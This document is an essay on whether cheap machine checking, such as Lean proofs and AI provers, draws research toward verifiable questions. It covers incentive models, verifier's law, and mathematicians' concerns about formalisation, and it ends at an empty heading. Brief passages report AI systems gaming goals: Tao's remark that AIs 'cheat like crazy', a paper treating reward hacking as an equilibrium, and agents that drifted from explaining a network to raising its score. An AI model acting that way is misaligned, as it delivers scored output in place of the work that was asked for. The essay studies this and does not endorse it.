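# The streetlight effect: does research drift toward what machines can verify?

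## What the streetlight effect is and what machines can check

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer probably lies. In research, it means choosing questions by how easy they are to investigate instead of how much their answers matter. Scientists and philosophers have complained of it for decades. AI gives the complaint a new form, because AI systems now produce proofs, programs and experiments faster than people can read them, and computers can check some of this output easily and the rest hardly at all. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten long-standing open problems, each with a proof that a machine could check. If such results are easy to confirm, researchers, funders and AI companies have a reason to want more of them, and perhaps to neglect questions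 where only informed people can tell good work from bad. Mathematicians and AI researchers disagree about whether this is happening.

### The man under the lamp

The name comes from a joke. A policeman finds a drunk man on his hands and knees under a street lamp, looking for his keys. The man dropped them some way off but is searching here because the light is better. The oldest printing known to O'Toole (2013), who posted in *Joke*, a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, is in the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924. In that version, which has no drunk, a man who lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue is looking for it in Copley Square. Another message in the thread gives a 1932 version from a scouting magazine, also without a drunk, and one from a 1945 joke dictionary that includes the drunk, the lamppost and the policeman.

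The philosopher Abraham Kaplan turned the joke into a criticism of method. In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), his book on behavioural science, he told it about a lost house key and called the fault "the drunkard's search". He applied it first to philosophers, whose tidy reconstructions of scientific logic, he said, explained little about how scientists reason, and then to behavioural science. Farris (1968) retold Kaplan's story to a conference of personnel administrators in *The Drunkard's Search in Behavioral Science*. He complained, among other things, that companies judged behavioural research by short-term productivity, when he thought its main benefits lay elsewhere and took longer to appear.

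The journalist David Freedman used the name "streetlight effect" in 2010, in Discover's *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong*. Demirdjian and colleagues had already used it in the title of a 2005 computer-vision paper, which *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) cites. Freedman's main example is a class of heart drugs. Cardiologists knew that heart-attack patients with steady heartbeats had the best odds of survival, so in the 1980s they prescribed drugs that steadied the heartbeat. By Freedman's account, the drugs were also killing about 56,000 patients a year, which cardiologists realized only in the early 1990s because they had been tracking heartbeats rather than deaths.

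A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about, as the heartbeat did here. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop tracking what people meant it to measure. A steady heartbeat was associated with survival until doctors began to act on the heartbeat directly. The streetlight effect can occur without Goodhart's law, as when a field spends years on a minor question using a sound measure. AI systems optimize hard for any measure they are given. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that AIs with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal".

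Studying what is easy to measure is sometimes sensible. Freedman conceded that researchers often cannot cleanly measure what matters, and that a study large enough to settle a medical question may take more than a decade. Noam Chomsky has told the same joke to describe science, saying that scientists look where the light is because they have no other choice. The man in the joke is foolish because he knows he dropped his keys somewhere else, but researchers usually don't know where the answer is.

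### How a machine checks a result

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof in a formal language. The one most mathematicians use is Lean. Take the claim, an example from The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, that the sum of two even numbers is even. An ordinary program could try a million pairs and establish nothing about the next pair. In Lean the user first defines "even": a whole number n is even if there is a whole number k with n = k + k. Then, given m = a + a and n = b + b, the proof runs

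m + n = (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b),

so a + b is the k that the definition requires. Lean treats the statement as a kind of specification and the proof as a program that has to meet it. A small piece of code, the kernel, goes through the steps and accepts only those that follow from the definitions, from earlier theorems or from a few axioms. The rearrangement in the middle, for example, relies on the rules that order and grouping make no difference in addition. Without them the kernel rejects the proof.

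The kernel is software and can have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have therefore written versions of it in several languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. Such bugs do occur. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, posted an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, if you take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat, you always reach 1. Kumar then found that the same method made Lean accept a false statement. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) that the kernel was skipping a check on one kind of definition, and that Lean's developers released a fix on the day they received the bug report.

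A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In one of Du and Chung's experiments, the benchmark was 40 examples that test whether a model that reads images makes things up about them. The original model got 28 right. AI agents found that halving the output of certain components in its last two layers raised the score to 35. A program can count right answers instantly, and the count shows that the altered model did better on those 40 examples. Du and Chung tried more models and a larger set of examples to support the further inference that the altered model makes things up less in general.

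An automatic scorer is a program that turns a piece of work into a number. Some scorers run code and measure how well it performs. Du and Chung needed a looser one because they wanted to grade research reports. They gave a group of AI agents the question behind a published paper, withheld its findings, and counted how many the agents rediscovered. One paper was about an AI that had learned to solve a box-pushing puzzle, and they split its findings into 11 items. The language model GPT-5.5 then read the agents' reports and credited an item if a report stated something substantively similar and gave evidence for it. The average score was 8.33 out of 11. That score depends on human judgement, because people wrote the list, and on a model's imitation of human judgement, because GPT-5.5 decided what counted as similar. Experts who graded without seeing the scores largely agreed with the model,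 but this is still a much softer check than running a kernel and measuring its performance.

### Three questions inside "verified"

In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) separate three questions that are easily confused when a headline says a computer has verified a proof: whether each step follows, whether the formal statement means what people asked, and whether the result matters. The machine checks only the first. Similarly, a program can add up marks correctly even if the marks measure something other than what the researchers wanted to know.

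Suppose the user in the example above had mistakenly let k be a fraction. Every whole number would then count as even, since 3 = 1.5 + 1.5. The kernel would still accept the proof, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers. This mistake is easy to spot in a one-line definition. OpenAI's ten results are harder to read. Kallel and El Louadi found that the release contains about 20.6 megabytes of proof and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1, so the part a person must read is short. But the statements come with 218 of their own definitions, where they might have used Mathlib, the shared library that human reviewers maintain. Somebody has to compare each of these definitions with its usual meaning. According to the release's own records, an AI agent did the review.

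One of the ten is a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. Within a day, a critic objected that the groups in the construction lack a property the conjecture requires. Others disputed the objection, and the disagreement was still unresolved as of 28 August 2026. Kallel and El Louadi take the dispute as a sign of how scarce competent readers are. That seems right, but their own account suggests that the objection is weaker than it sounded, because they report that the formal statement includes the standard form of the property. If so, a sound kernel has already confirmed that the groups have it, and the remaining doubt concerns the other definitions.

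Kallel and El Louadi argue, crediting the philosopher James Fetzer, that a machine cannot answer the second question, whether the formal statement matches the informal one, even in principle. To compare the two by machine, someone must first write the informal question formally, and then the same question arises about whether that version is faithful. They conclude that only a human judgement can end the regress, but the argument shows only that something other than a formal proof must end it. A language model can also read a Lean statement and give an interpretation, which may often be correct but comes with nothing like the kernel's guarantee. Easy machine checking also takes away a safeguard that refereeing used to provide, since a referee who worked through a proof line by line would usually notice if the statement made no sense.

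A formal proof can also fail to match the paper published with it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the proof do not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. If the team is right, mathematicians who study the paper to understand the certified proof are studying a different argument.

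The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, is a case where much remains open even though the other two questions have good answers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with its model Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib checked that the code compiles and that it states the right hypothesis, and that they expressed confidence in it. Alpöge wrote that the code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". It matters a great deal that the hypothesis is true, but nobody has yet produced a readable explanation of the proof or can say what it teaches. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) makes a similar distinction for science at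 large. A computer can run a program or check a formal theorem, but experts still have to judge novelty and explanatory value.

### Three places where research can drift

Research can drift toward what machines can check when people choose a question, when they word it, and when they reward the finished work.

Du and Chung asked agents to explain how a certain kind of neural network keeps track of time. The agents often worked on improving the network's memory instead, where they could measure progress with a number, and they rediscovered only about 42 percent of the original paper's findings. Du and Chung call this drift toward an easier direction the streetlight effect, though they grant that the easier direction had scientific value.

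Drift is harder to see when the wording of a question changes but its name stays the same. The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74 percent. The usual statement concerns the limit of the density over larger and larger regions. Thomas Hales's Flyspeck project, which produced the formal proof, instead showed that the density within a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r. As r grows, the error term c/r approaches zero, which gives the usual statement. Hales was open about this change, which made the work manageable. But Kallel and El Louadi relay a later observation by Scharf that Hales's c depends on the arrangement of spheres, while the intended statement has one c for all arrangements. This did little harm, since the limit for any single arrangement is the same, but the mechanical check did not reveal the difference.

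Rewards can drift even if every researcher chooses and words questions well. Under Du and Chung's scoring rule, even a brilliant finding scored zero if it was not on the list. Institutions can set their rules differently. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the Riemann hypothesis, but it requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians, so a Lean certificate alone is not enough to win the prize.

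### A smaller share or a smaller amount

Much of the dispute is about whether hard-to-check work is losing share or shrinking outright. Nee and colleagues counted new mathematics preprints by main subject for January to August of 2025 and the same months of 2026. The total rose by a third, from 27,102 to 36,126. Combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements and a field with many problems that suit computer search, grew by 57.4 percent, and its share of the total rose from roughly 10 to 12 percent. The other subjects, taken together, therefore lost share, but they still grew by about 30 percent, and 29 of all 30 subjects expanded. (The shares and the 30 percent growth are calculated from their figures.)

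Neither reading settles much by itself. Combinatorics is at best a rough stand-in for checkable work, and the study's data are counts of papers, not hours worked, and do not show how much of the growth AI caused. If AI makes papers easier to write, researchers can publish more on a subject while spending less time thinking about it. Some resources are also fixed, so giving more of them to one kind of work leaves less for the others. Kallel and El Louadi treat the supply of experts able to judge a claim in a specialised field this way, as fixed for years at a time. Permanent posts and referees' time are probably closer to fixed than the number of preprints is.

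There are three main views about easy machine checking. The first is that it narrows research, because effort, wording and rewards all shift toward what a machine can confirm. The second is that it widens research, because people can try more things, and bolder ones, when mistakes are easy to catch. The third is that machines should take over the checkable work so that people have time for the rest, which helps only if people use the time that way.

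## How cheap checking could narrow research

Easy checking can narrow research even when researchers act sensibly. They can respond to the credit on offer, use the best tools they have and write for reviewers who are short of time, and still do more checkable work (work whose results a machine can test easily) than their field needs. The argument about credit is the oldest, and economists have worked it out in the most detail.

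### Pay for the measurable part of a job

Around 1990, Americans were arguing over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built a model in which the opponents can be right.

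In a simple version, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure the results of only one. The employer offers a wage

w = αx + β,

where β is a fixed sum, x is the measured result and α is the bonus per unit of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that the cost to the worker depends only on total effort, so that the two tasks compete for the same time and attention. They also assume that people do a certain amount of work without any bonus, because up to a point they like working.

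A worker who responds to the wage puts each extra hour into whichever task pays more for it. The unmeasured task pays nothing extra, so any bonus for the measured task draws all of the effort there. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even with a good measure of the other task. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time. Homeowners want prompt work, but they also want care and helpful advice, which they can't measure.

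In research, the worker is a scientist, and jobs, grants and reputation take the place of the bonus. The fit is imperfect, because the model explains how a sensible employer *avoids* the distortion, by not offering a bonus that would ruin the unmeasured work. Nobody sets the terms of scientific credit as a whole. A university can pay its professors a fixed salary, but it can't stop other universities, prize committees and newspapers from rewarding a certified theorem. So the distortion could last longer in research than in a firm, though this is an inference from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, not a result they prove.

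The result also depends on the tasks competing for a worker's effort. If work on one makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task can increase both. For example, writing a definition in Lean might expose a confusion in the underlying concept, in which case credit for formal work would encourage conceptual work too. Where tasks compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong bonuses, and the other the rest, with weak bonuses. This works only if the tasks can be separated. A worker paid by the piece can always hurry, and the employer can't assign the care each piece needs to someone else.

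### Ten hours of research

An invented example shows how large the effect might be. A researcher has ten hours a week and spends c of them on checkable work and u on hard-to-check work, whose worth only informed people can judge. The credit for the week is

p√c + q√u,

where p and q set how generously the field rewards each kind. The square roots mean that each extra hour on one kind of work adds less than the hour before. The researcher gets the most credit when the last few minutes of each kind bring in the same amount:

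p/(2√c) = q/(2√u), and so c/u = (p/q)².

If the field rewards both kinds of work equally, the researcher spends 5 hours on each. If it doubles the credit for checkable work, the researcher spends 8 hours on that and 2 on the other kind. If both kinds still matter equally, the true value of the week is √c + √u, where c is the hours spent on checkable work and u is the hours spent on the other kind. That value falls from 4.47 with the even split to 4.24.

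That is a loss of only 5 percent, although hard-to-check work has fallen by more than half. Small distortions of credit do little harm in this example because the first hours of any work are the most valuable, and the researcher still puts those in. But if checkable work earns ten times the credit, the researcher spends about six minutes a week on hard-to-check work, and the value drops to 3.46. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case, in which unmeasured work earns nothing, corresponds to q = 0, where hard-to-check work stops.

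The same shift can also be right. Suppose AI really doubles the value of an hour of checkable work, so that the week is worth 2√c + √u. Then the 8–2 split yields 7.07 and the even split only 6.71. The double credit is accurate, and a researcher who kept to the even split would get less out of the week. Someone who saw only the hours could not tell this case from the first one.

Both things may happen together. If AI doubles the value of checkable work and the field quadruples the credit for it, the researcher spends about 9.4 hours on it and 0.6 on the rest. The resulting value, 6.90, is lower than the best split would give but higher than an even split would. A field can therefore over-reward checkable work and still produce more value than if it had ignored AI.

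The total number of hours may change too. With 30 hours and double credit for checkable work, the researcher spends 24 hours on checkable work and 6 on hard-to-check work, an hour more than hard-to-check work got originally. (With 25 hours, it would get the same as it did originally.) If both kinds matter equally, the value is 7.35, less than the 7.75 from an even split of 30 hours but far more than from either split of ten hours. The extra 20 hours could come from AI systems that can do only checkable work. A researcher who gets credit for their output would add 4 hours of checkable work and spend the other 6 on hard-to-check work. But the gain may disappear if supervising the AI systems takes up the researcher's week.

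### Tools that are best at checkable work

In the example, AI raised the value of checkable work without changing the value of other work. The way AI companies train their models gives a technical reason to expect something like this.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores that its attempts receive. On a programming task, for example, the model writes many programs, and another program runs a set of tests on each one and returns a score. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it produces more attempts like the successful ones and fewer like the failures. This process is repeated over many tasks, and nobody has to read the attempts. If a person spent ten minutes judging each one, ten thousand attempts would take nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year.

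The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general prediction in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku, which takes a while to solve but can be checked quickly. Others are much harder to check than to do. It takes seconds to propose that people eat only bison and broccoli, but years to find out whether the diet is good for them. Wei's verifier's law is that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check.

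Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. Writing a formal proof typically has the first four, if quality means correctness. Developing a new account of what a scientific concept means has none, because informed people may disagree about it for years and there is no score to compute.

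Wei's evidence doesn't support a claim as precise as "proportional". He notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, researchers have mostly measured progress on tasks that are easy to check, and we can't tell from their results how much slower progress is on other tasks. The mechanism is still plausible, since a model can get far more training on a task that a program can score.

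In *Verifiability*, a post from November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy writes that a model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Older software automated what people could specify step by step, while AI automates what they can verify. On tasks that nobody can score automatically, a model has to imitate human examples or carry over what it learned elsewhere, which Karpathy considers weaker than practice. He expects creative and strategic work to lag behind mathematics and code.

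He has since qualified this. In an April 2026 interview (Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026), he said that a model's strengths depend both on what is verifiable and on what the AI companies care about. For example, GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, largely, he believes, because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data. He also complained that a model able to restructure 100,000 lines of code will advise him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away when he wants to wash his car. That question has a clear right answer, so difficulty of checking can't fully explain the failure. Companies build practice tasks in areas where they expect to make money, which may exclude many checkable research problems.

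Karpathy also thinks that people can make almost everything verifiable to some extent. For writing, he suggests a panel of language models as judges. Wei makes the related point that checking becomes easy once somebody has written an answer key or a good set of tests. If they are right, tools for hard-to-check work will improve too. But a model trained to satisfy the panel may learn to write what the panel scores highly instead of what is good. Preparing a task for checking also takes effort, and people will tend to do it where they expect the effort to be worthwhile.

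Better tools for checkable work would draw researchers to it even if the rules for credit stayed the same. Much of that movement would be sensible, for the same reason the 8–2 split was. It becomes a problem when AI makes checkable papers much quicker to write and committees keep counting papers as before. Researchers then earn more credit for an hour of checkable work because it produces more papers, whether or not those papers are worth more.

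Market prices might correct this narrowing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) places the limit of automation between measurable and non-measurable work, whereas earlier theory placed it between routine and non-routine work. It predicts that as machines make execution cheap, income will move toward verification and accountability, which remain scarce. By the same logic, good judgement about hard-to-check questions should become more valuable. But young researchers might not be able to make a living from it, since hiring committees may be slow to reward a skill they find hard to recognise.

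AI systems may drift for a similar reason. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to them, with the developer as employer and the AI as worker. A developer can score only part of what it wants from an AI, and training pushes the AI's effort toward that part. Du and Chung's agents behaved much as the model predicts when they set out to explain a network but spent their time improving its score. A researcher who gives such an agent a question could end up studying a more checkable one without choosing to.

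### Reviewers short of time

The third push comes from the people who judge research. Nee and colleagues point out that if each researcher writes k times as many plausible manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays the same, the time available to check each manuscript falls to roughly 1/k of what it was. After the rise of a third in mathematics preprints, the same readers working the same hours would have a quarter less time for each. The number of authors who posted at least five mathematics preprints between January and August also rose, from 1,234 in 2025 to 2,241 in 2026.

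Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer needs eight hours to check a proof by hand and one hour to decide whether the theorem matters. In nine hours, the reviewer can assess one ordinary paper or nine that come with a trustworthy machine check. An editor who wants quick decisions will welcome the nine. A paper that offers a new way to think about a subject can't come with such a check, and deciding whether it is any good might take more than nine hours. Funders face a similar choice between a proposal to produce a formal proof by a certain date and one to improve understanding of a subject.

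Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, makes a broader version of this argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it. He writes that problems obscure to them are also more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders, who therefore neglect them. Legibility in this sense is different from being machine-checkable. Many people can see why a disease matters without knowing how to test a theory about it, and few can read a 17-million-line proof, even if a machine can check it. But a certificate gives outsiders something definite to rely on, which makes checkable results more legible than they would otherwise be. One commenter on Dai's post suggested that legibility may correlate fairly well with importance, in which case many obscure problems are obscure for good reason. Dai gives no measurements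 to settle this.

The best worked-out account of overloaded reviewers actually recommends more checking. Lei You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model an author who puts a share e of their effort into work that would survive a careful check and the rest into making the paper look good. The author's payoff is

f(e) + (1 − v)γ(1 − e),

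where f(e) is the return on sound work, v is the chance that reviewers really check the paper, and γ is how well polish pays when they don't. As v falls, polish pays better and the author does less sound work. Take f(e) = ln(1 + e) and γ = 1 as an illustration. If reviewers check half the papers, the author puts everything into sound work. If they check a quarter, the share drops to one third, and if they check none it drops to zero.

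On this account, easier checking protects research because reviewers can check more papers and researchers gain less from polish. This is a serious objection to the narrowing argument. But You and his colleagues represent a paper's worth by a single number, which for mathematics combines correctness with conceptual novelty. A Lean certificate establishes correctness but doesn't measure novelty. Everyone benefits if reviewers use the time it saves to think about novelty, but if they treat the certificate as a sign of general quality, it becomes another very convincing form of polish.

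The remedy they propose could reduce this narrowing or add to it. They want conferences to check whether a submission's main claims correspond to code, data, proofs or planned tests, and to give a full review only to papers that pass. They offer this as an alternative to higher barriers to entry, which they fear would suppress risky ideas. The screen seems reasonable for a paper about an experiment, but a paper whose contribution is a distinction or an objection might have no such material, and it would then miss out on a full review unless the organisers made an exception.

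### Limited effort and skewed credit

All of this depends on effort being limited. If AI freed up enough time, hard-to-check questions could get more time than before even if the division were badly skewed, as they did with the 30-hour week. AI time that can be used only on checkable tasks counts if it frees people from those tasks. The extra time doesn't help when a question needs one of the few specialists who understand it and that person is busy reading certified proofs.

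The argument also depends on more credit going to work that is easier to check, which none of these models establishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom take the measures as given, and You and his colleagues assume that polish is rewarded. The Clay Institute's prize rules show that credit in mathematics doesn't come only from correctness. Studies of publication metrics and of scientists who use AI offer some evidence on whether scientists' rewards and choices do shift in this way.

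Even where credit does shift, the ten-hour example produces a loss only if the original division of time was right. Suppose the field had been giving hard-to-check work twice the credit it deserved. The researcher would have been spending 8 hours on it and 2 on checkable work. Doubling the credit for checkable work would then bring the split to 5 and 5 and raise the value of the week from 4.24 to 4.47. Someone who thinks a discipline has long given too much credit to clever arguments nobody could test might accept every step of the incentive argument and welcome the result.

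## Mathematicians who fear that proof assistants will shape mathematics

In the ten-hour example, credit changed how long a researcher spent on each kind of work. Some mathematicians worry that even people who keep working on the same subject may come to think about it differently once they have to write it in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026) gathered several of these worries, which differ enough that a good answer to one often doesn't address another.

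### Attention to the program

The historian Stephanie Dick studied mathematicians at Argonne National Laboratory who worked with AURA, an early program for proving theorems. They left AURA much of the scratch work that usually starts a proof, such as trying cases, building examples and looking for patterns. Venkatesh (2025), in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, quotes her conclusion that the resulting insights "were not about the mathematical problem at hand" but about how the program behaved. Dick told Quanta Magazine that she has found many such cases. She thinks Lean might lead people to develop concepts that are easy to formalize, perhaps without noticing.

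OTTER, a later Argonne program, gives an idea of how far the program and the problem can come apart. A group is a set with a way of combining two elements and a way of undoing it, such as the positive and negative whole numbers with addition. McCune used OTTER to prove that one equation is enough to define a group:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u.

Anyone who knows the usual rules can check that this holds in every group, because z, y and x each cancel and only u remains. It is harder to show that the equation implies the usual rules. OTTER's proof takes about thirty lines. Venkatesh, a number theorist, prints the first three and challenges the reader to get from one to the next. He says he could never define groups this way in a course. Someone who spent a year with OTTER might become very good at predicting which equations it could handle but learn little about groups.

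AURA and OTTER searched for proofs by themselves, though, while a mathematician who writes Lean by hand usually has to know why each step works. Dick's worry seems weaker when people write Lean by hand, and stronger when an AI agent writes the code and the mathematician mostly learns how to instruct the agent. Dick's historical cases show that attention can move in this way, but not how often it does among people who use Lean.

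### One definition where several would do

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, is concerned about Mathlib, Lean's shared library. A group of Lean users decides which definitions go into it, and later theorems build on their choices. Riehl told Quanta Magazine that these people are trying to do their best for the community but must settle on one answer even where "there's not one correct decision". Users can write their own definitions, as OpenAI did for its ten results, but Mathlib's theorems don't apply directly to those definitions.

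Often the choice makes no logical difference. In the early 1900s, American mathematicians published definitions of a group with three, four and five axioms, and all of them describe the same objects. A library can adopt any one and prove the others as theorems. But Venkatesh argues that two equivalent descriptions can lead people to different ideas. One of his examples is that a square matrix A, a square table of numbers, can be written as

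A = QR,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length one, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. Pure mathematicians learn much the same fact as a recipe for turning any set of coordinate axes into perpendicular ones. Someone who thinks in matrices can multiply the factors in the opposite order, RQ, factor the result and repeat. For most matrices, this process approaches a triangular table whose diagonal lists the eigenvalues of A, numbers that scientists and engineers often need. The procedure, called the QR algorithm, is fundamental to numerical computing. In the language of axes, swapping the factors makes little sense. Pure mathematicians did not discover the algorithm, and Venkatesh thinks their language made it harder to think of.

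That explanation is plausible, but numerical analysts also needed eigenvalues more urgently, so the language may not be the only cause. Either way, it helped that a second community did linear algebra in its own style. Aravind Asok of the University of Southern California wants to keep that kind of variety. "I don't want any mathematics where one mode dominates," he told Quanta Magazine.

Avigad (2023), in *Mathematics and the formal turn*, is much more enthusiastic about proof assistants but accepts that libraries standardize definitions and that too much uniformity may be bad. He adds that formalizers often revise even basic definitions. For example, when one contributor added a more general theorem to Mathlib, Lean's library, the software could flag every later theorem that no longer needed a certain assumption. Nobody can do that for fifty years of journals, so Mathlib may be easier to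 change than the ordinary literature. However, a revision still replaces one shared definition with another, and Asok wants several in use at once.

### Time away from creative work

In the Mastodon thread *I don't want to formalize any of my work on mathematics*, the mathematical physicist John Baez gave Riehl's point about consensus as his first reason and boredom as his second. He also wrote that formalizing "steals time from creative thought". Quanta Magazine reports that putting definitions and proofs into Lean usually takes months and sometimes more than a year. Andrej Bauer, who defended proof assistants in the same thread, conceded that the current tools take some time from creative thought, although he and others also use them to explore new mathematics.

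In return, mathematicians get certainty, but many of them don't feel they lack it. Asok thinks that mathematics is remarkably robust even though the literature contains many errors. At a panel in 2023, Avigad asked three mathematicians to name the main challenges facing their subject, leaving technology aside. Venkatesh and Riehl talked about the sheer volume of papers. Only Sophie Morel named correctness as a primary concern. Three panellists are a small sample, but their answers fit the explanation in *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026). It argues that formal mathematics is unpopular because developers design proof assistants mainly to certify results, while most mathematicians are much more interested in communicating ideas.

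### What proofs are for

Venkatesh told Quanta Magazine that proof is a fundamental part of mathematics, but he questions whether it should be "the defining feature". According to the magazine, Descartes took rigour to mean being able to hold an idea in your head and see why it is true. Mathematicians later came to mean that every line of an argument can be checked. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), they have been reluctant to relax this standard partly because they have seen so much bad mathematics from people who did.

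Venkatesh is also interested in the concepts that people invent while proving theorems. A concept condenses many facts into something one person can keep in mind, so people need fewer concepts when a machine can remember and calculate for them. The appendix to one of his papers builds an elaborate set of ideas to find out whether a single number is positive or negative. He likes these ideas, but says that he and his co-authors would not have made the effort if a machine could have settled the sign. The theorem would have been the same and nobody would have known that the ideas were missing, although the team might have spent the time on a better idea.

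In the talk *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*, the number theorist Michael Harris (2021) said that mathematicians value a proof for its beauty, its influence and the understanding it gives, as well as for its validity. Validity is usually the routine part, and the only part he expects automated checkers to help with. He suggests that if ten experts had to write out Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as a sequence of logical steps, they would produce ten different versions, and each expert would call theirs Wiles's proof. A Lean file records one such version, and may be correct in every line without showing what the ten have in common.

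Harris also fears that machine-readable proofs could become an obligation, as typesetting did. Mathematicians used to give their manuscripts to technical typists. Then publishers came to expect authors to typeset papers themselves in LaTeX, the leaders of the profession went along with it, and the typists' job disappeared. If proofs had to be machine-readable, perhaps nobody but the author would need to understand a proof that a machine could read.

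### Belief as a social process

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made an older version of this argument about understanding in 1979. They argued that people come to rely on a theorem because many others have read, doubted, simplified, taught and used it. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the success of proof assistants doesn't refute this view, though readers have often thought it does. They say the three never claimed that mechanical checking would fail, only that it isn't what makes mathematics trustworthy. The mathematician William Thurston made a related point in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), which *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) summarises as the view that mathematical understanding starts with a proof and doesn't end there.

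DeMillo and Lipton returned to the argument after OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, with claims of full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls the release "industrial pollution". Lean had verified 162 of the manuscripts, but DeMillo and Lipton say that an unreadable proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and that nobody can learn a technique from it to use elsewhere. They also endorse Terence Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more illuminating ones.

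Knowing only that a statement is true can still be very useful. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a reliable certificate for the hypothesis would let mathematicians drop that condition from all of them. DeMillo and Lipton answer that interesting conditional theorems are valid whether or not the condition holds. That is correct, but if the condition is false, the theorem may be of no use to someone who needs its conclusion.

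Their example of Euler's formula is more persuasive. For a solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces, Euler claimed that

V − E + F = 2.

Euler's formula holds for a cube, where vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the result is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside. Euler hadn't excluded such shapes because the concepts he needed to do so didn't exist yet. Mathematicians took about a century of counterexamples and argument to settle on a good definition of a polyhedron. If Euler had needed to write his definition in Lean, he might have discovered the problem at once, since Lean's kernel would have rejected any proof that covered the picture frame. He might also have restricted the theorem to convex solids and moved on, without asking why the hole in the frame changes the result from 2 to 0.

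Some of the paper's other claims are wrong or poorly supported. DeMillo and Lipton predict that formal provers will "always" report failure on truly interesting theorems, but provers have accepted Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze. They say that Nanoda, an independent checker, also missed the error in the false Collatz proof, which would weaken the case for relying on several versions of the kernel. But the article they cite is dated June 2026, and Kumar posted that proof in July. They also say, without a source, that OpenAI quietly withdrew some of its manuscripts because of errors.

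The philosophical paper *Epistemic Value of Proof* reaches a similar conclusion in calmer terms, arguing that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. Yet Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) observes that mathematicians' careers depend on what kinds of theorems they prove and how many. DeMillo and Lipton object that mathematicians also honour people who prove an old theorem in a better way. Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg, for instance, won acclaim for an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after others first proved it.

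### The Bourbaki precedent

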